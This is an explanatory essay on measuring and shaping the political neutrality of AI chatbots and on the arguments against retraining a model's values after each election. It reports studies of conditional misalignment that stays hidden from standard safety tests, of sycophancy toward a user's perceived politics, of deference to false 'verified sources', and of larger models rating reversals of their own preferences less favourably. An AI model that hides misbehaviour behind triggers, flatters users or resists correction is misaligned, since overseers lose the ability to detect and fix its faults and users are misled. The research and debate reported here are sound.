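Anthropic tests for political even-handedness with pairs of opposing prompts, the method that the White House budget office later recommended to federal agencies. AI News reports that the first published version of the test, from November 2025, had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, research questions and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether both sides got equally good help, whether each answer acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

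The table shows the share of pairs that passed the first measure. The November 2025 figures come from Fortune, and the April 2026 figures come from Anthropic.

| Date of test | Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 | 66% |
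| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The latest score comes from a post Anthropic published before the midterms. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic did not state how many pairs of mirrored prompts it used, which model graded them or how large the margin of error was. The site ran its own 36 pairs through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with a judge from another company. The two models passed on 34 to 36 pairs. That is consistent with Anthropic's 99%, but also with a lower rate, since a model that treats 92% of pairs fairly would still get a perfect score on 36 pairs about one time in twenty.

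Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in Free Systems that, besides the risk that the judge shares the model's bias, the public has little reason to trust a developer's grading of its own product. Anthropic's results show no obvious favouritism, since Claude ranked two rivals above itself in 2025. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude was also stricter than GPT-5 in some of their disagreements, failing pairs in which both sides got helpful answers but one answer was clearer or better supported. But Hall and his colleagues found that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans, and adding a second model as judge doesn't fix this.

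OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, put about 500 questions on 100 topics to its models, in wordings that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then checked the answers for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- amplifying the user's charged language
- dismissing the user's view
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. But most replies have nothing to do with politics, so this figure makes the problem look smaller than it is. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues. If the share were the same for ChatGPT, 0.01% of all replies would be about 0.17% of the political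 ones.

### The Washington Post's test

Even 0.17% is very far from what the *Washington Post* found in 2026. The newspaper put about 30 political questions to six models and classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* give these results:

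| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Anthropic's test checks whether a model helps conservatives and liberals equally well, mostly using prompts from users who have already taken a side. The Post instead tested what a model argues when the user has not taken a side. A model could pass Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for and against the death penalty, yet still oppose the death penalty whenever someone simply asks about it.

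The Post's instructions also made balance difficult. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level, and 30 words leave little room for two sides. A critic of the method later reran the questions under other conditions, with these shares of left-only answers:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
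| No style instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No style instructions, and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions on which almost everyone agrees, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. For example, one of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. The Decoder reports that only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. Gemini's answer counted as balanced, but few conservatives would feel that the other models had treated them unfairly by omitting that argument.

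The lean remained in the rerun. Under stricter scoring, which also counted answers that covered both sides but favoured the left, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions leaned left at least slightly, compared with 30% of Claude's. Language models from OpenAI and Anthropic again judged the answers. The Post was probably right that the models lean left and that GPT-5.5 leans further than Claude, but its percentages are weak evidence of how the models answer in ordinary use.

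Human readers also see a political slant in models' answers. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and showed them to more than 10,000 Americans. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the questions, people rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in models from seven. Readers saw a slant four times as strong in OpenAI's models as in Google's. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers rated the answers as less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more.

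Models rank differently when tested in long conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced model in the Post's test but came last in Vetto's, where the most common failure was drifting toward the user's opinion under sustained pressure. A model could therefore do well on all the short tests and still give in to a user who keeps arguing.

### Neutrality as equal approval

For all these tests, someone has to decide what a balanced answer looks like. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, proposes leaving that decision to the people who disagree. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view, among others. The best default would be the answer that the same percentage of each side approves, with that percentage as high as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of describing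 disputes in a way that all the main participants can accept.

Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage to $20 an hour, and researchers survey supporters and opponents about four possible answers. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the increase and mentions objections in one line | 85% | 25% |
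| Argues against the increase and mentions benefits in one line | 30% | 80% |
| Says vaguely that opinions differ | 40% | 40% |
| Gives detailed arguments for both positions | 60% | 60% |

The rule selects the last answer. It rejects the vague one because equal approval alone is not enough.

Suppose 75% of supporters and 65% of opponents approve of a fifth answer. Both sides like it better than the 60–60 answer, but strictly requiring equal approval would rule it out. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. That version is more sensible, and it favors the fifth answer because at least 65% of each side approve of it.

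The size of each side does not matter under this rule. If supporters of the increase grew from 45% to 55% of the public, the chosen answer would stay the same as long as each side's idea of fairness did. An election alone would therefore not change the model's default, whereas a rule that matched vote shares would change it after every election.

Stray applied the idea to a harder question, whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. A small Llama model generated three answers, one leaning toward yes, one leaning toward no, and one listing arguments for both. Stray expects the third to come closest to equal approval but did not survey anyone to check. People who feel strongly about a dispute tend to see even careful coverage as hostile to their side, so Stray thinks the best possible answer might get only 20% approval from each side.

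### When one side is wrong about the facts

The rule works poorly when the two sides disagree about a fact and the evidence clearly supports one of them. For example, an accurate answer to whether childhood vaccines cause autism states that large studies have found no link and explains why some parents suspect one. Suppose that 90% of people who accept the evidence approve of this answer, but only 35% of people who believe in a link do. Suppose also that 60% of the believers approve of a second answer, which presents the matter as an open dispute.

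The outcome then depends on how many of the people who accept the evidence consider the second answer fair to their view. If 50% do, it beats the accurate answer, because its lower approval rate is 50% and the accurate answer's is 35%. If only 30% do, the accurate answer wins, even though the evidence about vaccines is the same.

Stray expects accurate answers to do better in general, because people who care about evidence will not approve an answer that omits it. But the survey measures only whether people think an answer represents their view fairly. A misleading answer can represent both views fairly and still give the false impression that scientists are divided.

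Stray's other safeguard is to include only positions that many people hold or that affect many people. A model need not discuss a flat Earth every time someone asks about the planet's shape. But if the user believes in a flat Earth, Stray would have the model include the best arguments for it, in the hope that the user finds the arguments for a round Earth more convincing. If an important policy depended on the question, everyone might need to see the arguments for both. This approach treats people with respect, but it also gives a false belief more space as it spreads. Stray acknowledges that someone could exploit this by making a fringe position look popular, for instance by planting text in the training data.

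A better rule would first exclude answers that contain false or misleading statements and then choose the remaining answer with the highest approval on both sides. Somebody would then have to decide which facts are settled, which the approval rule was partly meant to avoid. Hall accepts that developers must make this decision and wants them to publish how their models make it. Models can also be too cautious about treating a question as settled. In February 2024, Google's Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more, an error Google quickly fixed.

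Surveying the public about every possible answer would also cost too much, so Stray suggests training a model to predict each side's approval, much as a reward model predicts raters' preferences. Mazeika and colleagues' simulated citizens show the danger, since a prediction of what Republicans would accept depends on the model's picture of Republicans, which may be wrong. Stray thinks that even with good predictions, it may be practical to consider only three to five groups per question.

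### A menu of viewpoints

Hall would keep a neutral default and let users choose other viewpoints. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* (December 2025), Hall describes a small web app that answers a political question neutrally, then offers a list of ideological perspectives, such as libertarian or MAGA. The app sends Gemini different instructions for each perspective, including recommended reading for that persona.

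Hall proposes letting users choose a viewpoint mainly as an alternative to quiet personalisation, in which a chatbot infers a user's politics from past conversations and adjusts its answers without telling them. Something like this already happens, as Timoneda found using scripted conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model agree with users too readily. A person who picks "conservative" from a menu at least knows that the answer is conservative. The federal purchasing rules also allow partisan answers that users request.

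Hall sketches three ways to build the choice into a chatbot:

- **An invitation after the answer.** The model answers neutrally and offers a deeper analysis from a named viewpoint. This interrupts the user least, but few people may accept the offer.
- **Answers side by side.** The user sees two or more perspectives at once. This guarantees exposure to other views, but it takes longer to read, and someone has to decide which perspectives to show.
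- **A persona chosen in advance.** The user selects a viewpoint before asking anything. This is the most explicit choice, but most conversations aren't political, and people may forget what they selected.

If a company writes the personas itself, its version of a conservative could easily be a caricature. Hall suggests asking political groups to write their own, letting anyone offer personas in a marketplace, or basing them on the published texts and speeches of well-known politicians. Political groups are likely to write personas their supporters recognise, but they would also have a reason to make them as persuasive as possible, so the company would still need rules about accuracy.

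### Are some viewpoints easier to imitate?

Letting users choose a viewpoint is fair only if the model represents each one about equally well. Models do change their answers on request. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) had seven leading models answer a 70-item political questionnaire as 12 personas, from moderate to extreme. The persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas far apart, but they would have been lower if the models had resisted changing their answers.

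The models moved further for right-wing economic personas than for left-wing ones, an average of 52 points compared with 38 on scales from 0 to 100, because they started on the left and had further to go. A larger shift does not mean a closer imitation. For example, if a model starts at 70 on a scale where 0 is a pure free market and 100 is full socialism, a right-wing prompt might move it 59 points, to 11, and a left-wing prompt 22 points, to 92. The right-wing prompt causes the larger shift but leaves the model 11 points from its target rather than 8. Bućan and colleagues found the same pattern, with average distances from the target of 11.5 points for the extreme right-wing persona and 7.9 for the left-wing one.

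Starting positions explain the results for authority and liberty less well. The models began near the middle of that scale, at about 56 out of 100. The most authoritarian persona lowered their score by about 50 points, to about 6, while the most libertarian one raised it by only 29, to about 85. So the models seem to have imitated authoritarians more fully than libertarians.

Smaller models show a clearer imbalance. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models with 200,000 invented personas, then added explicit political labels. Right-authoritarian labels moved every model in the intended direction. Left-libertarian labels moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics, though all the models with 70 billion or more parameters responded correctly. A menu built on a small model might therefore offer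 a left-libertarian option that is less left-wing on economics than the default.

People with mixed views may be the worst served. In Bućan and colleagues' results, the models rarely combined left-wing economics with traditional social values, or free-market economics with progressive ones, even when the prompt asked for both. A voter who wants generous public pensions and strict limits on abortion would tend to get standard liberal or standard conservative answers. Extreme left-wing views were also hard to elicit, since five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers for the most radical persona than for the next most radical one.

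Both studies used questionnaires with fixed options, so they measure a persona's political position but not how well it argues. Korver and colleagues found hostility in role-playing models, which is a reason for concern. Developers could check for this by showing a persona's answers to people who hold that view, much as Stray proposes for neutral answers, and asking whether the answers reflect what they think.

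### Hearing only one's own side

People who choose a viewpoint will often choose their own. Hall cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their politics, although these chatbots left them less informed. But Hall's own study with Westwood and Grimmer found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. Both findings may be right, since people can value neutrality when they rate an answer for a survey and still enjoy agreement in everyday use. One experiment Hall recommends would compare how well informed people are after using an open menu and after quiet personalisation. No company has published such a comparison.

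The risk that users won't see objections to the viewpoint they choose depends heavily on the design. It is highest with a persona chosen in advance, because someone who set a chatbot to "socialist" a year ago may never see the main objections to socialist views. It is lower when someone reads a neutral answer before asking for the socialist view, since they have already seen those objections, and lowest when the answers appear side by side. A developer could make personas less risky by having the setting expire after each conversation and having every persona state the best argument against its own position.

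Separate chatbots for separate audiences, such as Gab's Arya, go further than a menu of viewpoints. Hall sees some merit in them because no single company then dictates values to everyone, but Stray argues that even a partisan chatbot has to answer countless questions its designers never considered, including disputes in other countries. One example is whether Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to Armenia or Azerbaijan. Researchers found that models' answers changed with the language of the question. American party labels don't indicate how a chatbot should answer it, so the default still matters.

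The neutral default matters in American elections too. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that, in the week Anthropic analysed before the election, people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People asked for help deciding much more often in lower-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests and may have no party label to guide them, so they are less likely to know which viewpoint to pick from a menu and more likely to rely on the neutral answer.

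## Technical arguments against retraining a model's values after each election

Researchers, companies and governments have all changed models' political answers, but there is no known case of a developer retraining a model because a new party took power. The technical arguments about doing so are based on cases that are only partly similar.

| Case | Who chose the target | Method | How far the effect spread | What outsiders could see |
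|---|---|---|---|---|
| RightWingGPT | David Rozado | Supervised fine-tuning | To new questions in political tests | The method and main sources of text |
| PoliTune | A research team | Preference optimisation | To reasoning and truthfulness as well as politics | The method and the training pairs |
| Simulated citizen assembly | Citizens played by a model under researchers' instructions | Supervised fine-tuning on votes | To new pairs of mostly familiar outcomes | The method and the instructions |
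| GPT-4.1 trained on economics | A research team | Supervised fine-tuning on 200 answers | To all ten other subject areas in the main analysis | The data and test questions, but not the trained models |
| Grok | xAI and its owner, Elon Musk | Mainly system prompts | To the right on some subjects and to the left on others | Most of the prompts, but not the training |
| Chinese chatbots | The government | Filtered data, fine-tuning and separate filters | To other sensitive topics, and abroad through published weights | The national standard, but not the companies' training |
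| US federal purchases | The president and his agencies | Contract terms | No general shift in public chatbots so far | The terms, but not what vendors changed |

The research models are the easiest to inspect, but hardly anyone uses them. xAI and the Chinese developers keep most of their training private. If such a company retrained its model after an election, users would probably discover any side effects by encountering them.

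### Unplanned changes

The first argument is that retraining a model to follow each new government would also change it in ways that nobody chose. This is true if the developer has to train the model on the government's views about some set of issues, and if that training changes the model's answers about other issues.

The economics experiment supports the second premise well, and the spread can reach well beyond politics. Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 accurate answers about food safety, written in the style of a wellness magazine that contrasts "clean" food with "contaminated" food. They sent it messages from users with dangerous delusions and scored how firmly it corrected them. The original model scored 0.74 and the retrained one 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the retrained model called the wish to take "decisive action" completely understandable.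 Training on the same facts in a plain style made the model slightly less credulous, so the style must have caused the problem. A model trained on a government's speeches and documents could pick up their style as well as their content.

Edits can also fail to have the intended effect on the subjects they target, as when xAI's prompt changes moved many of Grok's answers on social issues to the left.

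The best reply is that developers can contain much of the spread to other subjects. The economics data had less effect on Gemma than on GPT-4.1, and mixing in ordinary examples reduced the spread. Graham and colleagues also found that the spread was weaker when they rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's conversational tone. They suggest checking for it before training by putting a few of the training examples in the prompt and seeing which other subjects the model answers differently. But this check would have failed for the right-leaning economics data, which barely changed answers on other subjects when it was placed in the prompt.

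Whether side effects build up from one election to the next depends on where each retraining starts. Suppose each retraining shifts some unrelated behaviour by a random amount, typically 3 points in either direction. If the developer keeps retraining the same model, the typical shift after four elections is 3 × √4, or 6 points. If the developer goes back to the same saved version each time, the typical shift stays at 3 points. A low-rank adapter makes this easy, because the developer can replace one government's adapter with the next government's. However, few commercial models stay in use long enough to go through four elections.

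The argument also applies to all other fine-tuning. A company that trains a model on business advice also risks shifting its politics, but few people would conclude that companies should never fine-tune. The evidence is a good reason to test the model on many subjects after a political edit, including seemingly unrelated ones, but not a decisive reason to avoid the edit.

### Repeating the safety tests

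Retraining changes a model's weights, so a developer cannot assume that earlier safety test results still apply to the retrained model, even if the new training data contain nothing harmful.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, neither of which contained questions about safety. They tested the models with 440 unsafe requests, on subjects from hate speech to terrorism. Both models fulfilled substantially more of these requests after fine-tuning on either dataset.

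The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times and changed only the seed. In the most extreme case, one version of Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%. A developer who retrained and tested a model only once could therefore misjudge the method.

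The researchers also had Llama write its own answers to the same questions and trained it on those. This did much less damage, which suggests that the damage comes more from new content in the training data than from fine-tuning itself. If so, political retraining is a risky kind of fine-tuning, because it is meant to teach the model answers it would not otherwise give.

Three members of the same team later reported milder results. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Both models with 8 billion parameters finished about as safe as they started, and one with 4 billion became safer. Only the smallest model became less safe on average.

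They also found serious faults in the tests. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one Qwen model answered even unsafe requests with a single letter, and the automated judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Scoring the same models by harmful content and by refusals led to different conclusions about their safety. These results weaken the claim that fine-tuning usually makes a model dangerous, but they strengthen the case for retesting, since a developer cannot predict whether fine-tuning will make a model more or less safe and should not rely on a single judge.

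Even careful retesting can miss a problem that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no malicious answers to the usual test questions. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were malicious.

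Another of their experiments is closer to retraining after an election. They trained models first on insecure computer code, which makes them misbehave in many situations, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The second round seemed to repair the models, which now passed the standard tests. But they still gave malicious answers when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as Python code, because this resembled the first round of training.

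A model retrained from one government's views to another's might return to the old views when a question resembles the earlier training data, for instance by naming the previous president. Nobody appears to have tested this with political data. Training each version from a saved model that has had no political training would avoid the problem, because no version would have learned from an earlier government's data.

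This argument does not hold for large companies that don't hurry, because they replace their models often anyway. Anthropic published even-handedness results for new Claude models three times in twelve months, while the United States holds federal elections every two years. A developer that made its political changes as part of a planned release would need few extra tests. However, a new American president takes office about eleven weeks after the election, and a developer trying to meet that date might cut its testing short. Retesting is also a heavier burden for a small organisation that adapts an open model and would otherwise leave it alone for years.

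Changing the system prompt instead of retraining would still require new tests, because a test result applies to a model together with its prompt. Grok, for example, praised Hitler after xAI accidentally restored a few old instructions.

### Learning to agree with whoever governs

The third argument is that a model retrained after every change of government might learn to agree with whoever is in power. This rule fits all the training and is simpler than learning each government's views in turn. A model that learned it might also repeat a government's false claims, or support a leader who had seized power illegally.

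Research on sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is a reason to take this seriously. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave political questions to six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and varied only how the person asking introduced themselves. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". On 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, the researchers checked whether each model answered more like Democrats or Republicans.

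| Person asking | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No stated identity | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On a finer measure of the distance between answers, the average move to the right was about eight times as large as the move to the left. This may be partly because the models started on the left and had little room to go further. Törnberg and Schimmel also suggest that models already answer as if the user were on the left. When they asked the models which answer an unidentified person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that models' reports about their own reasoning are unreliable, but the result raises the possibility that models lean left in ordinary tests partly because they tailor their answers to an imagined academic.

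Sycophancy takes more than one form, so a developer could not capture it with a single measurement. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of information about a user. Some prompts gave only a political identity, such as "Committed Conservatives", with a short description of that group. Others gave an opinion about the issue but no identity. Three models, two of which were also tested, scored the answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

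All 13 models moved toward the views they associated with the user's identity, although the user had expressed no opinion. But the models that responded most to identities tended to respond least to opinions. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, right-wing and left-wing identities produced answers 15.8 points apart, yet the model moved slightly away from any opinion the user stated. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 4.6 points for identities and 10.3 for opinions. Deference to an identity was also harder to notice. The judges found that 38% of answers to a stated opinion presented one side as the only defensible one, compared with 30% of answers to an identity and 18% when the user revealed nothing.

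Deference to official-sounding sources seems to be a separate tendency. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, the note reversed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. A more tentative note had less effect on every model tested with it.

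Kumar and Chopra then looked for the internal signals behind this behaviour. In Qwen 3.5, removing the signal associated with the source reduced agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points, but agreement with a wrong user by only 17. Removing the signal associated with the user reduced them by 11 and 42 points respectively. Two other models gave similar results. Training a model to stop flattering its users could therefore leave its deference to official sources largely intact. None of these studies measured deference to governments, which would need its own test.

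These experiments show that models already adjust their answers to people and sources, but not that retraining a model after each election would make it defer to power. There is good reason to doubt that it would, because a model retrained once is trained only on the current government's views. If nothing in the data mentions who governs, the model cannot learn from it that its answers are supposed to follow the government.

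The model could still learn the rule in other ways. A developer might label the training examples with dates or the name of the party in office, or might train the model to agree with the current administration. If the developer retrained the same model after several elections, traces of the earlier rounds could remain. The pretraining data could also include news articles about the practice. Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions without being told to, and a model that had learned that its developer followed the government might look up the government's opinions in a similar way.

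### An experiment on deference

No published experiment appears to have trained a model to follow whoever governs. In the closest one, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama on the votes of simulated citizens, but the target never changed and had no connection to a government. The Chinese models have followed only one ruling party, so their behaviour cannot show whether they would keep that party's views or switch if another party took power.

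Researchers could test the difference with an invented country. They would create two parties and assign their positions on 60 issues at random, so that a model could not rely on its knowledge of real parties. Then they would train copies of one open model in different ways on 40 of the issues.

| Version of the model | Training answers |
|---|---|
| Government-following | Match the party in office on the date given in the question |
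| One-party | Match the same party on every date |
| Random-switching | Switch between the parties equally often, regardless of who governs |
| Successive | Match the current government, with a new round of training after each election and no dates or party names |

The other 20 issues would show whether the training had spread. Three further tests would look for deference:

- A new party wins an election, and the prompt describes its programme. Does the model adopt the programme as its own view?
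- A general seizes power and announces a programme. Does the model adopt that one too?
- The government publishes a false unemployment figure, and the prompt also contains the correct data. Which figure does the model give?

If the government-following version adopted the general's programme and repeated the false figure more often than the one-party and random-switching versions, it would have learned to defer to power. If it followed the elected party but not the general, it would have learned something narrower and less dangerous. It might also follow neither, having memorised which answers go with which dates.

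The successive version matters most in practice, because a developer would probably retrain without labelling the data. If it produced no more deference than the one-party version, the argument would apply only to developers who teach the rule openly. Fraser and colleagues' results suggest repeating every training run with several random seeds. Researchers could also look for an internal signal associated with governments, as Kumar and Chopra did for sources, and check whether removing it ended the deference.

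This warning is plausible, but no one has yet run such an experiment to test it. The argument is strongest against a developer that adopts the winner's views after each election, and weakest against one that matches its training answers to vote shares, since a narrow change of government would barely alter those answers.

### Stability and correctability

A capable model may also resist changes to its values. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models rated large reversals of their own preferences less favourably than smaller models did, though this does not show that current models actively resist retraining.

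This concern can support opposite policies. A developer could settle a model's values early and then leave them alone, so that the developer never has to overcome the model's resistance. But fixing a model's values is dangerous if they are wrong, and developers have made serious mistakes, such as the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. If developers could not correct such faults, models would keep them. Regular retraining might also help developers notice when their models become harder to change.

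However, a developer can correct a model without following an electoral timetable, by retraining it when tests or users reveal a fault. An election result is not evidence that the model's answers have become less accurate or less fair. Whether the result gives the developer some other reason to change them depends on arguments about democratic authority, which tests of the model cannot settle.

A developer who wants the model to follow elections could put the political values in a system prompt instead of training them into the weights, so the next version wouldn't inherit them. The main drawback is that a prompt may work poorly when the government's views differ greatly from the model's.

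A prompt would also control only part of what users see. Fu and colleagues gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona in the system prompt. The persona explained about 11% to 25% of the variation in the models' political positions, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far those positions shifted in response to a user's identity or opinion. A new prompt after each election would therefore change the model's default positions, but users who revealed their politics would still pull its answers toward their own side.

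## Political arguments: elections, persuasion and the incentive to capture the model

Even if developers could change a model's politics without side effects, letting election winners choose those politics could still be a mistake. It would raise the stakes of elections, give officials a power that voters may not have meant to give them, and perhaps help them stay in office.

### A reason to fight over the model

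In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, considered what goal programmers should give a superintelligence, an AI so capable that its goals would shape humanity's future. He didn't want programmers to write in their own values, so he proposed that the AI first work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then act where those wishes agreed.

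One of his reasons was to avoid "creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", meaning the process the AI starts with. If the first team to succeed could impose its values on everyone, people with other values would have good reason to stop that team or succeed before it did. A process that includes everyone's wishes gives them less reason to fight over it.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with al-Qaeda programmers who are building such an AI and worry about making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist doing the same job. Telling the atheist to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they need advice that both sides could accept. They should then follow that advice themselves.

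The rule that models should follow whoever wins the election partly passes this test, because it names no party. A Republican who wants models to lean toward Trump under this rule must accept that the models will lean toward the next Democratic president. But the rule still gives each side more to gain from winning.

A standard economic model of contests shows the effect. Suppose winning is worth *V*, the two sides spend *x* and *y*, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The first side's expected gain is:

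*V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

When the sides are equally matched, each does best by spending a quarter of *V*, the value of winning. If control of the government is worth 100 and control of models' values adds 20, each side's spending rises from 25 to 30. Each side still has a 50% chance of winning, so the extra spending is wasted.

Tying a model's values to election results makes winning more valuable, but how much more depends on the rule. In the earlier example with options A and B, replacing a narrow Trump victory with an equally narrow Harris victory moved the model's target by less than one point under vote-share matching. If the model adopted the winner's views, the same change would move the target by 50 points. The capture argument is therefore a strong objection to adopting the winner's views but a weak one to matching vote shares.

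This argument is also weaker for a chatbot than for a superintelligence. Elections already decide who controls armies and taxes, and losers usually accept the result because they can win next time. Similarly, a developer can easily reverse a slight political lean in a chatbot. People also have a motive to fight over models when companies control them. Musk, for example, founded xAI partly because he disliked the politics of other chatbots. The argument becomes stronger as models take over more important work and their values become harder to reverse.

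Yudkowsky wrote that he might scrap his own solution within a year, and conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, recommends the idea only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals.

Current models also struggle with a much simpler version of the task. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025) had four models vote on policies on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As "delegates", the models predicted how each person would vote. As "trustees", they estimated how each outcome would affect the person in the short and long term, and chose the better one.

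When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, their votes on disputed issues moved toward the models' own default opinions. Among GPT-4o's simulated voters, support rose from 66% to 98% for more immigration and from 65% to 100% for universal healthcare. On issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, the trustees generally moved closer to the experts. Estimating a person's long-term interests is a crude substitute for Yudkowsky's idea, but the results illustrate how a model's own politics can re-enter through its estimate of what people really need.

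### What an election authorises

Winning an election gives officials specific legal powers, such as commanding the army or proposing a budget, but not authority over the opinions built into a tool that all citizens use, including those who voted for the other side. If a chatbot's default views followed those of the party in power, an opposition campaigner who asked for a plain summary of the government's tax plan would get one that favoured the plan. Few people would accept a new government rewriting encyclopedias to favour its policies.

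In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley makes a related argument against matching the majority. Masley describes a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. If residents vote on every new building, the Muslims may never get a mosque, even though each vote is democratic. Masley contrasts this with pluralist democracy, in which people with very different beliefs share control of the government without forcing one way of life on each other.

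Masley also notes that more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slave-holding Confederacy, favorably than unfavorably, and is glad that the main chatbots do not reflect this opinion. Some respondents may have confused Davis with Thomas Jefferson, as Masley acknowledges. The example is a good reason not to settle historical questions by opinion poll, but it helps less with questions such as how high taxes should be. Masley is also happy for models to reflect some values that city dwellers hold and most Americans do not. Conservatives object to this, and the mosque example supports their objection too, since a minority of developers should not impose its way of life either.

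The argument from authority is an objection to changing a general-purpose model whose users don't expect the government's view. It still allows governments to take part in public debate. Elected governments set school curricula, run health campaigns and defend their policies on official websites. A government could also offer a chatbot that explains its programme, as long as users know whose chatbot it is.

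### The civil service and the law

A model used inside government could handle a change of power much as a neutral civil service does, by taking on new tasks while keeping the same values. Most British civil servants keep their jobs after an election. Their code requires them to serve the government of the day, whatever its party, and to act in a way that would let a future government trust them too. An official may draft a tax cut for one minister and a tax rise for the next without adopting either minister's opinions.

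The analogy between chatbots and civil servants has limits. Civil servants serve ministers, while a public chatbot serves its users, so its role is closer to that of a librarian who helps readers of every party. Some government jobs are openly political. A new American president fills about 4,000 positions with political appointees, and could reasonably want a model that writes speeches supporting the president's programme. Using that model to decide who receives disability benefits would be much harder to justify.

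Civil servants must also obey the law, which limits their obedience to ministers. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions, should likewise serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. American soldiers must already disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is unclear. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which assesses the proposal, notes that it builds on long-established legal rules about people who act on behalf of others.

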